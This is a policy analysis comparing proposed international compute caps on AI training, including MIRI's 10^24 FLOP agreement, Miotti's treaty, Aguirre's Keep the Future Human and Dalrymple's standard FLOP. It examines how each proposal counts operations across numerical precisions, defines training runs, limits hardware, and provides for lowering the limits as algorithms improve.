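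One difficulty with waiting, which neither side resolves, is that researchers may not be able to show that they can control a very capable model without training one. Miotti proposes an agency that would study highly powerful systems and could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely. The treaty does not specify whether the agency may train above 10^24 FLOP to obtain that evidence. The institute's agreement leaves some room for this, because its technical body can allow larger runs for certain activities, including safety evaluations.

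### How the institute arrived at 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants people to have the most advanced AI they can without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. Setting the compute limit too low would lose the world a great deal of value, while setting it too high could be disastrous. The ideal limit is just below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

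Nobody knows that figure. Scaling laws forecast only a model's prediction error, so a forecaster still has to work out which real abilities go with which error. Researchers can link the error to scores on standard tests, but tests that reflect what a model can do in the world are notoriously hard to make. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly. The institute thinks solid forecasts might become possible during a halt, once that progress had stopped.

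The institute also suspects that the danger may be close. When it wrote its explanation, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated researchers particularly worry the institute because, if many people had access to them, inspectors could hardly verify a ban on research into better algorithms.

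The institute prefers a starting limit that is probably lower than necessary, because negotiators can raise it later. Scher and colleagues point out that if the limit is too high and somebody trains a dangerous model, governments would have to control who runs AI models as well as who trains them, which would be much more invasive.

To turn that preference into a number, the institute looked at existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a slightly lower limit, 10^24, because they expect models trained with that much compute to be harmless with current algorithms, and because a lower limit leaves some margin for algorithms to improve. DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient reference point, not a boundary between safe and dangerous models, since the institute believed in 2025 that even frontier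 models were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to it.

The size of the buffer depends on the model used for comparison. It is only threefold relative to DeepSeek-V3, and at *g* = 3 one year of algorithmic progress would use it up. The institute expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, so by then a model at the limit might match or surpass DeepSeek-V3. Relative to Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, the buffer is about 500-fold. The comparison with Grok 4 is closer to the institute's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence, not to keep every new model below DeepSeek's level. Neither comparison shows how far the limit is from the danger itself, which remains unknown.

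The oversight limit of 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform that much computation. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists would not cross the limit by accident, and models trained with that much computation have seemed harmless so far.

That argument works for people who buy chips but less well for people who rent them. The institute estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about $1 million, so a 10^22 FLOP run would cost about $10,000 at the same price per FLOP. A small research group could afford that, but it would then need inspectors from two foreign governments, or from its own and one other, to approve the run in person. The rule would not catch hobbyists by accident, but it could easily discourage legitimate academic work.

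The institute acknowledges that higher limits would be easier to enforce, because outsiders are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips performing a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips performing one of 10^24. It gave this little weight. It also rejected an even lower limit that would stop any new model from surpassing existing ones. Someone worried about unemployment might want such a limit, because even slightly better models could eliminate many jobs, but the institute's main concern is superintelligence.

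The institute calls the result a gamble. It is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that existed before the agreement, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally afterwards. The second figure is lower because inspectors do not see runs below 10^22 FLOP.

### The case for a limit a thousand times higher

Aguirre shares much of the institute's outlook. Keep the Future Human argues that nobody could control a superintelligence and that the world should not build one. It recommends a precautionary approach in a footnote, because a developer that has spent a fortune on a system will face enormous pressure to use it. These views could support a limit below the frontier, but Aguirre chose a higher one because other rules would provide much of the protection.

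The cap is meant to stop AI systems from rapidly developing into superintelligence in a runaway process. It covers running models as well as training them, so that nobody can make up for a smaller model by running it at enormous speed. Aguirre thinks the two limits together would probably prevent a runaway, but concedes that they might still permit some powerful and dangerous systems. He adds that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI that could seriously disrupt society unless the limit is "quite low".

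For those systems, Aguirre relies on liability and regulation. Developers of the most dangerous models, which combine high ability, great generality and the capacity to act with little human supervision, would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or that it can guarantee the system's safety. Aguirre expects that most companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could control it. Licensing would follow, because Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm.

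A high limit also makes the cap easier to introduce. Only a few large companies train models with close to 10^27 FLOP. At the institute's price of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, such a run would cost around $1 billion. The chips also come from a handful of manufacturers, and Aguirre wants those firms to build controls into the hardware so that a data centre cannot secretly exceed the limit. A low limit needs much closer supervision. Under the institute's agreement, governments would have to find and monitor every cluster with more than sixteen H100s, which Scher and colleagues expect to be difficult.

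Aguirre's plan is weakest below the cap. Liability deters a company only if it expects the harm to be limited enough for a court to deal with afterwards. Licensing takes time, and Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. Meanwhile, a developer could keep training larger models up to 10^27 FLOP, with better algorithms each year. The plan also requires a regulator to judge whether a developer's safety argument is sound, which the institute believes nobody can do yet.

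The dispute therefore depends less on compute than on whether regulators can tell safe models from dangerous ones. If they can, a high cap does little harm, because licensing will catch most of the dangerous models below it. Otherwise the cap is the only safeguard, and setting it above every existing model is hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra, which used slightly less compute than Aguirre's limit, is the first model OpenAI has designated Critical for cybersecurity. This is only weak evidence for the institute's position, because the designation concerns hacking, not superintelligence, and OpenAI identified the ability before releasing the model.

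### Models already above the limit

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from training models comparable to ones that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded that level in mid-2025, and developers have published many of them. It seems odd to prohibit a company from training a model that its customers can download for free. The limit is also a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and training above that threshold is still legal. A government that has just told companies to evaluate their largest models may find it hard to explain why it now wants to ban smaller ones.

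The institute answers partly with history. Arms-control treaties have often set limits below the level that countries had already reached:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of them.
- The START treaty of 1991 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each.

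These cases show that great powers sometimes agree to give up weapons they already have, but the comparison is imperfect. The navies destroyed their extra ships, and inspectors could count the warheads that remained, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The agreement does not try to, and lets people keep using every model that existed before it took effect.

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty is stricter. It would require states to prohibit the development of systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as their "possession and use". GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, is over that limit. Read literally, the treaty would have required governments to shut down ChatGPT, and today it would require them to search private computers for copies of DeepSeek-V3. The institute's rule is far easier to carry out.

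If a limit below the frontier leaves old models legal but bans new ones, companies also have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs before the agreement takes effect. The institute replies that a new model trained with later methods could be more capable than an old one of the same size, so a ban below the frontier prevents advances that a ban at the frontier would allow.

A developer could also continue to train an existing model, so the agreement counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. This is about 3% of the compute that DeepSeek used for V3 and 0.25% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open model in Epoch AI's estimates given earlier. Scher and colleagues chose the figure to prevent large modifications while leaving people free to make small ones. Modifications that use between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP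 would still need permission.

In the early years of an agreement, the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training might matter more than the 10^24 FLOP limit on training. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would start far behind the largest existing ones, so the most capable legal system would probably be an older frontier model with further post-training. Post-training can make a model much more capable, but the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite do not show how much of that gain a developer could get with 10^23 FLOP, and the amount would vary with the method.

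The smaller limit is also easier to evade. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, a tenth of the time needed for 10^24. Somebody with a downloaded frontier model could therefore break the post-training ban with $500,000 worth of chips.

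## How each proposal counts compute

Miotti's draft treaty and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement both ban training above 10^24 FLOP. But they define an operation differently, and on one reasonable reading Miotti's treaty permits four times as much arithmetic. The proposals also differ in which computations they count as part of a training run, and several add limits on chips or on speed.

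### Numerical precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits make the stored value more exact. A 32-bit format stores pi as 3.141593, a 16-bit format stores it as roughly 3.14, and a common 8-bit format rounds it to 3.25.

Arithmetic is faster with fewer bits per number. An H100 calculates about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 bits (half precision). Training works despite the rounding because it adjusts each parameter slightly many times, and most of the errors average out. Developers usually do most of the multiplication in 8 or 16 bits and keep a more precise copy of the parameters. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits.

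An inspector who knows only how long the chips ran cannot calculate the FLOP, because the count also depends on numerical precision. At full speed, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day in 16-bit precision and 1.7 × 10^20 in 8-bit.

### One run under four rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 8-bit operations. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but gives no way to convert other formats, so the total depends on the reader:

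- If only 32-bit operations count, the total is zero, and any developer could escape the treaty by switching to 8 bits. Miotti can hardly have intended this.
- If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, because they use the same number of bits, the total is 2.5 × 10^23.
- If every operation counts as one, the total is 10^24.

Scher and colleagues closed this gap in the institute's agreement. A developer must report either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher. Converted by bits, the run equals 5 × 10^23 16-bit operations, but the developer actually performed 10^24 operations, so the run counts as 10^24.

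David Dalrymple (davidad) has proposed a unit called the standard FLOP, which counts an 8-bit operation as 1.0, a 4-bit operation as 0.7, a 16-bit operation as 1.2 and a 32-bit operation as 1.3. The training run comes to 10^24 standard FLOP, plus the compute used for any earlier models that contributed to it.

Aguirre's proposal has no precision rule. In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, he measures training compute "in FLOP or other units" and, for a simple model, accepts the total as developers customarily report it. He wants a standards organisation, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write the detailed rules. Companies would at first submit good-faith estimates every quarter and later have to provide cryptographic proof of their totals.

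The table compares this run with one of 10^24 32-bit operations. The comparison assumes both developers start from scratch and use only text written by people.

| Rule | 10^24 8-bit operations count as | 10^24 32-bit operations count as | Prohibition limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, converted by bits | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Miotti, one for one | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
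| Dalrymple | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | no figure |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^24, as customarily reported | 10^24, as customarily reported | 10^27 |

Converting operations by bits would let a developer perform 4 × 10^24 8-bit operations before reaching Miotti's ban, four times as many as it allows now. At *g* = 3, algorithmic progress takes about 15 months to deliver a gain that large. The conversion would also affect existing models, because the treaty bans possession as well as training. DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 operations are three times the limit when counted one for one. If they were all 8-bit, the conversion would reduce the count to 7.5 × 10^23 and the model would remain legal.

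The best conversion between number formats depends on how much an operation in each format adds to a model's ability. Dalrymple calls his weights negotiable and wants researchers to set them by comparing the prediction errors of training runs that differ only in format. If his examples are roughly right, a 32-bit operation is worth 1.3 operations in 8-bit, and conversion by bits, which counts it as four, badly undercounts 8-bit training.

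The institute's rule counts a 32-bit operation as two, which is probably too many. This has little effect on developers, since hardly anyone trains large models entirely in 32 bits. The rule may also be too strict on 4-bit training, because it doesn't lower the count for less precise arithmetic. But it needs no experiments, and no new coefficient each time a chip company introduces a format. A treaty with a table of weights for different formats would give developers a reason to look for formats whose weights are too low.

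### What belongs to a training run

The institute's agreement defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale searches that train trial models to find the best settings. Aguirre doesn't count discarded trials. If a company trains 20 trial models with 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best, Aguirre counts 10^23 FLOP. Under the institute's definition, the search appears to be one run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the institute's limit.

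Miotti doesn't define a training run. The treaty bases its limits on the compute "required to develop" a system, which could mean only the final run or also include failed experiments.

Aguirre and Dalrymple count much more of the compute behind a model than the institute does. Aguirre includes every computation whose result could have changed the model, and traces these back through the data and any earlier models. The total for a fine-tuned model therefore includes the training of the original, and the total for a distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output) includes the training of the larger model.

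If a developer fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the institute counts only the fine-tuning, which needs approval but falls within its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre adds the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the model, which makes the total about 760 times higher.

That method works for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but with a limit of 10^24 FLOP it would forbid any change to the largest open models. The institute therefore counts new work separately.

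Counting only new work creates two loopholes:

- **Splitting.** The institute's post-training limit applies to each run, and the agreement has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of 10^23 FLOP would together reach 10^24. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22, so they could refuse the later ones. Below 10^22 nobody has to ask. Under Aguirre's rule, splitting a run gains nothing.
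- **Distillation.** Generating text with an existing model does not optimise any parameters, so it is not a training run under the agreement. A developer could train a new model with 10^24 FLOP on text written by Grok 4, and the total would still be 10^24. Aguirre would count more than 5 × 10^26. The institute does have another defence, because inspectors can examine the training data and allow only approved techniques.

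A developer who distilled a new model from GPT-6 Astra would also start close to Aguirre's own limit, however small the new model was, because the nearly 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI used to train Astra would count toward the new model's total.

Tracing a model's history is hard because web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text. Strictly, a developer who trains on these pages should count the training compute of every model that wrote some of the text. Aguirre stops tracing wherever a person has significantly changed the material. Dalrymple exempts a run that starts from random weights and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021. This exemption is easier to check, but the model would lack any later information. Without the exemption, the developer would need records that website owners mostly do not keep.

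According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the 2023 US executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act counts cumulative compute. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total when they are done to improve the model before deployment.

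### Limits stated in chips and FLOP/s

Inspectors can find chips more easily than they can reconstruct a training run, so some proposals also limit hardware. The institute's agreement requires governments to place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

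Training compute under this limit is the chips' speed multiplied by the training time. Sixteen H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 16-bit operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in about 730 days. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 8-bit training at half of full speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. In one year, an unmonitored owner could perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the amount the ban allows.

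In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a lower limit of "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024", which reviews tend to shorten to eight chips. Keeping nine GPUs "that powerful" without international monitoring would be illegal. On the book's website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* names the H100, a type of GPU, and estimates that nine would cost at least $270,000. Yudkowsky and Soares offer eight as an example of a low limit, not as the result of a calculation. Their draft treaty uses 16, which a note to the treaty describes as twice the book's clearly safe limit and likely still safe for some time.

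Aguirre's two hardware figures are far higher. A connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to continue computing. The ban at 10^20 FLOP/s applies only to inference, so a company could train on a faster cluster as long as total training compute stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

The table shows how long hardware at each figure would take to do a given amount of training, running at full speed in 16-bit precision.

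| Hardware | Operations a second | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 7.9 × 10^15 | 15 days | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 1.58 × 10^16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Aguirre's supervised cluster | 10^18 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| Aguirre's inference ban | 10^20 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

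Numerical precision also affects these limits. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The H100 figure fits 16-bit arithmetic, but a B200 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at that precision, so it would take about 400 B200s to match. The figure of 100 is right only if the B200s use much lower precision, such as 4-bit.

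The institute's agreement has a similar gap. Its chip rating multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision keeps the same rating, but the training limit counts every low-precision operation in full. If developers learned to train well in 4 bits on chips built for it, 16 H100-equivalents could perform 6.3 × 10^16 operations a second and reach 10^24 in six months, and inspectors would still have no right to monitor the cluster.

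The words "from 2024" matter because chips keep improving. If the rule allowed eight chips of any kind, an owner could replace eight H100s with eight B200s and reach 10^22 FLOP in about six days instead of 15. Each new generation of chips would raise the limit without any change to the treaty. A limit in H100-equivalents, like one in FLOP/s, fixes the total speed, so an owner who switches to faster chips has to keep fewer of them. For example, 16 H100-equivalents is only six or seven B200s. H100-equivalents don't account for a chip's memory, which also affects training, but Scher and colleagues consider speed more important.

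A limit set at a fixed computing speed covers cheaper equipment every year. Aguirre cites a finding that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 after five years. A rule that now affects companies and well-funded laboratories would then also cover small firms and some individuals, and inspectors would have many more clusters to find.

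## Provisions for lowering the limit, and the efficiency gains they assume

Most people who have proposed compute caps know that better algorithms weaken a fixed limit, and several write that the limit will have to fall. None of the proposals in the table gives a decline rate, the factor by which to cut the limit each year. Only David Dalrymple's has a written schedule, and it raises the limits a little every day. Two others cite an annual efficiency factor but include no rule for changing the limit based on it.

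| Proposal | Direction of change | Who decides | How often | Annual efficiency factor cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Down | Nobody named | No interval | None |
| AI treaty letter, 2023 | Down | Nobody named | No interval | None |
| Miotti, 2023 | Down, according to the summary | A yearly conference, later an agency | At least once a year | None |
| Dalrymple | Up every day, down after a discovery | A schedule for rises, an expert board for cuts | Daily for rises, as needed for cuts | None |
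| PauseAI, 2024 | No provision | – | – | None |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Down or up | An international agency | As needed | 2.5 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Down or up | A Director-General, then the United States and China | As needed | 3 |

### Commitments to a lower limit

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay called for lowering the ceiling over time to offset more efficient training algorithms. The open letter for an AI treaty called for a procedure to lower the thresholds for the same reason. Taken literally, both imply dividing the limit every year by *g*, the annual factor of algorithmic efficiency gain. That requires measuring *g*, and neither text names a body to do it.

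In the summary of his draft treaty, Miotti writes that the limits "will need to be lowered over time", but the articles only require governments to review the prohibition limit, not to lower it. Governments would meet in Geneva for this review one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that. Article III recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve and people find better ways of prompting (wording the instructions to a finished model), but governments could leave the limit at 10^24 FLOP and still comply.

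It is also unclear who would make the decision. Miotti has an international agency adjust both limits, but the treaty only commits governments to negotiate in good faith to create one. Until the agency exists, the yearly conference would presumably have to decide, and the articles on revising the limits include no voting rule. If the conference worked by consensus, one government could block any change. The treaty lets any state set stricter rules at home, but that state's companies would then face a limit that their foreign competitors did not.

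The policy paper *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) leaves updates to the limit to the Multinational AGI Consortium, a joint laboratory that would be the only one allowed to train models above it. The consortium would have the expertise, but each cut would also widen its monopoly, so it would have good reason to lower the limit on time and little reason ever to raise it.

Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, architectures or techniques that reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, and any advance that improves what AI can do. This is much broader than *g*. A method that halves the length of a training run by spreading it over more chips would count, even if the total FLOP stayed the same. So would a better way of prompting, which a measurement of training compute would miss. However, the articles on revising the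 limits don't use the term, and no improvement, however large, triggers a cut of a particular size.

### Limits that may fall, rise or stay put

Aguirre's two caps, on training and on inference, are "adjustable as appropriate" in Keep the Future Human. According to one of its appendixes, once governments had negotiated an agreement, an international agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that was safe, for example if there were provable guarantees of safety. Aguirre gives no timetable for either change.

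In a footnote, Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the same were true of the most capable AI systems. To keep its original effect at that rate, the cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall within five years to about 10^25, the level at which he initially wants developers only to file a report. He doesn't propose such a schedule. He expects that compute might eventually be such a poor measure of a system's abilities that governments would have to regulate risks or abilities directly.

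Other supporters of a cap have made the same concession. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes the joint laboratory, warns that a compute threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. Lowering the threshold over time delays this but can't prevent it.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades, so efficiency gains matter a great deal to its plan. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) summarises the plan as an international treaty with licensing based on compute thresholds, bans on dangerous abilities such as AI self-improvement, and mandatory safety justifications. The summary doesn't give a rate at which the thresholds would fall. If efficiency tripled every year (*g* = 3) for the full twenty years, the same compute would go about 3.5 billion times further by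 the end. A fixed compute threshold would not remain effective under those conditions, so the plan would depend on its other restrictions or on very deep cuts to the threshold.

PauseAI has no provision for changing its figure of 10^25 FLOP. The agency it proposes would meet periodically, but to discuss progress in AI safety research. In response to better algorithms, the group wants governments to consider restricting their publication, along with methods for training a model across many scattered computers and for getting more out of finished models. It cites the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all recent language models, and warns that a similar discovery could come at any time.

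Restricting publication would slow the spread of a new method, but the company that found it could still use it. Under PauseAI's rules, that company could train a more capable model without exceeding 10^25 FLOP or 10^12 parameters. Only the ability test or the agency, which has to approve all but the smallest runs, could stop that training run.

The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts from the same figure and would have the head of a new US department adjust it every year. One official can act faster than a conference of governments. But that official could also raise the threshold, and a later administration that disliked the pause could appoint someone to do so.

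### Dalrymple's rising limits

Dalrymple proposes two thresholds and gives no starting figure for either. Above the Frontier threshold, inspectors from governments or international bodies would oversee training runs in progress and could pause them. Above the Horizon threshold, training would be illegal by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on an explicit schedule. Dalrymple wants to avoid a sudden jump in AI abilities when a pause ends. During a long pause, chips and methods might improve so much that the first developers allowed to resume could leap several generations ahead.

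A neutral international board of experts would vote on lowering the thresholds after a discovery that made training more efficient. Dalrymple wants this process to be very fast but formally defined in law. The governments could not veto a cut, but any one of them could veto an exemption, because a run above the Horizon threshold would need both a supermajority of the board and the unanimous consent of the governments. Lowering the limit would therefore be easier than making an exception to it, which is appropriate for a precautionary cap.

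The weakness is that the limits go up if the board does nothing. If the daily rise were 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the Horizon threshold would be 44% higher after a year, and with *g* = 3 a developer at the threshold would have 4.3 times as much effective compute as at the start. The board is supposed to react to discoveries, but algorithmic progress also comes from many small improvements, none of which may seem to justify a vote. A board that met regularly to offset the accumulated gains would solve this, though Dalrymple doesn't mention one.

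### The institute's procedure, step by step

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement gives the most detailed procedure. A Director-General heads the technical body that monitors training. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sits above that body. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them.

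Suppose somebody discovers a method that trains models with a seventh of the compute. Under the articles drafted by Scher and colleagues, the limits could change as follows:

1. **The technical body learns of the discovery.** It sees the code and data of every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and can evaluate the finished models. It may also hear from whistleblowers or national intelligence services.
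2. **The Director-General judges the urgency.** If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP limits immediately. The same power covers the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.
3. **The change lasts for thirty days.**
4. **The Executive Council decides whether to keep it.** The United States and China must both approve. If either refuses, or if they can't agree in time, the old limit returns.

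If there is no urgent risk, the Director-General can still propose a change, and either country can veto it. The articles on training limits and on the technical body's powers contain no date for a regular review, so a cut depends on the Director-General starting the process. They also do not specify whether the Director-General may repeat an emergency change after it lapses. If repeats are allowed, the thirty-day limit would have little effect, and the Council would probably object.

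Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council lets an agreement respond faster because fewer governments have to approve a change. Two governments can veto a change, fewer than in a worldwide conference that works by consensus. But both of those governments have large AI industries. Either might block a cut that hurt its own companies more than the other side's, or hold up a cut to win a concession on trade.

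A government can partly make up for the veto by refusing to approve individual runs. Inspectors from both countries must consent to every run above 10^22 FLOP, so a government that wanted a limit of 10^23 could turn down every run above that figure, whatever the Council decided. But neither government alone can lower the 10^22 threshold or the number of chips that anyone may own without monitoring. Those limits matter most if a new method makes small runs dangerous. To offset a sevenfold efficiency gain, the 10^22 threshold would have to drop to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a day.

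*Article IV* of the version of the agreement on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lets a technical secretariat modify the thresholds. Exemptions need a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council, whereas in the institute's later text any Council member can veto one. Under the two-thirds rule, a large enough Council could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP over the objection of one major power.

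### The efficiency gains behind the institute's figures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation of its limits uses a *g* of about 3, meaning that efficiency improves about threefold a year. That estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared the compute that language models of different years needed to reach the same scores at predicting text. The institute adds that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend, but gives no figure. It also assumes that the agreement takes effect one to two years after the proposal. If efficiency improved more than threefold a year, the gap between the limit and DeepSeek-V3's training compute would be used up in less than a year.

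The institute wants to stop most of these gains rather than schedule cuts to offset them. Scher and colleagues argue that lowering the limits would not be enough. If the same ability needs a third as much compute each year, inspectors also have to monitor clusters a third as large to keep the same degree of control. The agreement starts with clusters of more than sixteen H100s. The equivalent threshold would be about five chips after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually, people could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

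Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. The institute worries most about discoveries like this, since they might come with little warning. If efficiency instead tripled steadily each year, governments would see the agreement weakening and have time to respond. The institute also worries that researchers might develop a way of building AI that does not use deep learning and needs so much less compute that lowering the FLOP limits would not help much.

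### Research restrictions and the list of permitted techniques

The agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems;
- methods for training across many scattered sites, or for evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI systems more capable in general.

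The agreement's list of permitted techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist, connects these rules to the compute limits. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors check the code before training starts. The list is meant to contain methods that existed before the agreement took effect. A researcher who secretly invented a better training method could therefore use it only in a run below 10^22 FLOP or on hidden chips.

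If the restrictions worked perfectly, *g* would be 1 and the limits would never have to fall. Scher and colleagues do not expect that, and they want inspectors to monitor medium-sized runs partly to detect algorithmic progress that occurs despite the bans. They don't estimate *g* under the restrictions, but even partial success would be valuable. If the restrictions cut *g* from 3 to 1.2, effective compute under a fixed limit would grow about 2.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

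There are several ways for progress to continue:

- **Better data.** The list covers methods of selecting and generating data, but a developer could apply a permitted method more carefully and end up with better data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims only that its agreement would limit improvements in data quality to some extent.
- **Better use of existing methods.** Developers rarely have time to combine all published techniques well. With no new ones allowed, they would have every reason to get more from the old ones.
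- **Methods that leave the parameters unchanged.** Prompting is outside the definition on which the list depends, although the research restrictions are meant to cover improvements in how people run finished models.
- **Additions to the list.** The technical body can modify it. Approving a technique that halves the necessary compute has the same effect as doubling the limit, and officials might make the change without thinking of it in those terms.

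A ban on research is also hard to verify, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see what a researcher is working on. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because there are few specialists. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Under their proposal, the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where former AI researchers worked, and place auditors in organisations that seemed likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

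The legal obstacles may be as serious. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone thinks of it. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. The government sued a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case, which might have decided the question. Nuclear secrets also mostly came from government laboratories, whereas AI research is mostly public and millions of people know at least the basics of the field.

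The idea has nevertheless spread beyond the institute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, adopts the institute's regime and includes a ban on research that would make the compute threshold less effective, such as research that increases general-purpose abilities or research on distributed training.

PauseAI's restriction on publications is milder than a ban on research and would be easier to enforce, since inspectors could read what people published. But it would limit *g* only for people outside the leading laboratories, which have the most chips.

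### How often to review the limit

Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs updating, and more often if algorithms or chips start to improve faster. Miotti's conference could meet as rarely as once a year. With *g* = 3, effective compute under a fixed limit grows threefold between yearly reviews but only about 1.2-fold between reviews two months apart.

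Heim and Koessler were writing about thresholds that trigger inspection. When such a threshold is out of date, regulators miss some models they should have examined, but they can often examine them later. When a cap that prohibits training is out of date, someone may legally train a model the treaty was meant to prevent, and nobody can be sure of withdrawing it afterwards. A cap therefore seems to need reviews at least as often as Heim and Koessler recommend for inspection thresholds.

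Frequent reviews are difficult for a treaty because two hundred governments can't easily meet every two months, whereas a regulator can change a number in its own rules. The practical solution is to let a small expert body make the changes, as the institute and Dalrymple both propose, but this requires governments to accept limits they have not negotiated.

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor President Biden's executive order sets a fixed interval for updating its thresholds. The Act requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly but did not explain how. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that numerical thresholds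 are particularly likely to become obsolete.

PauseAI's figure stayed the same from October 2024 to at least May 2026. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year (*g* = 3), a run of 10^25 FLOP at the end of that period would have been equivalent to a run almost six times as large at the beginning.

### Review by officials or a schedule in the text

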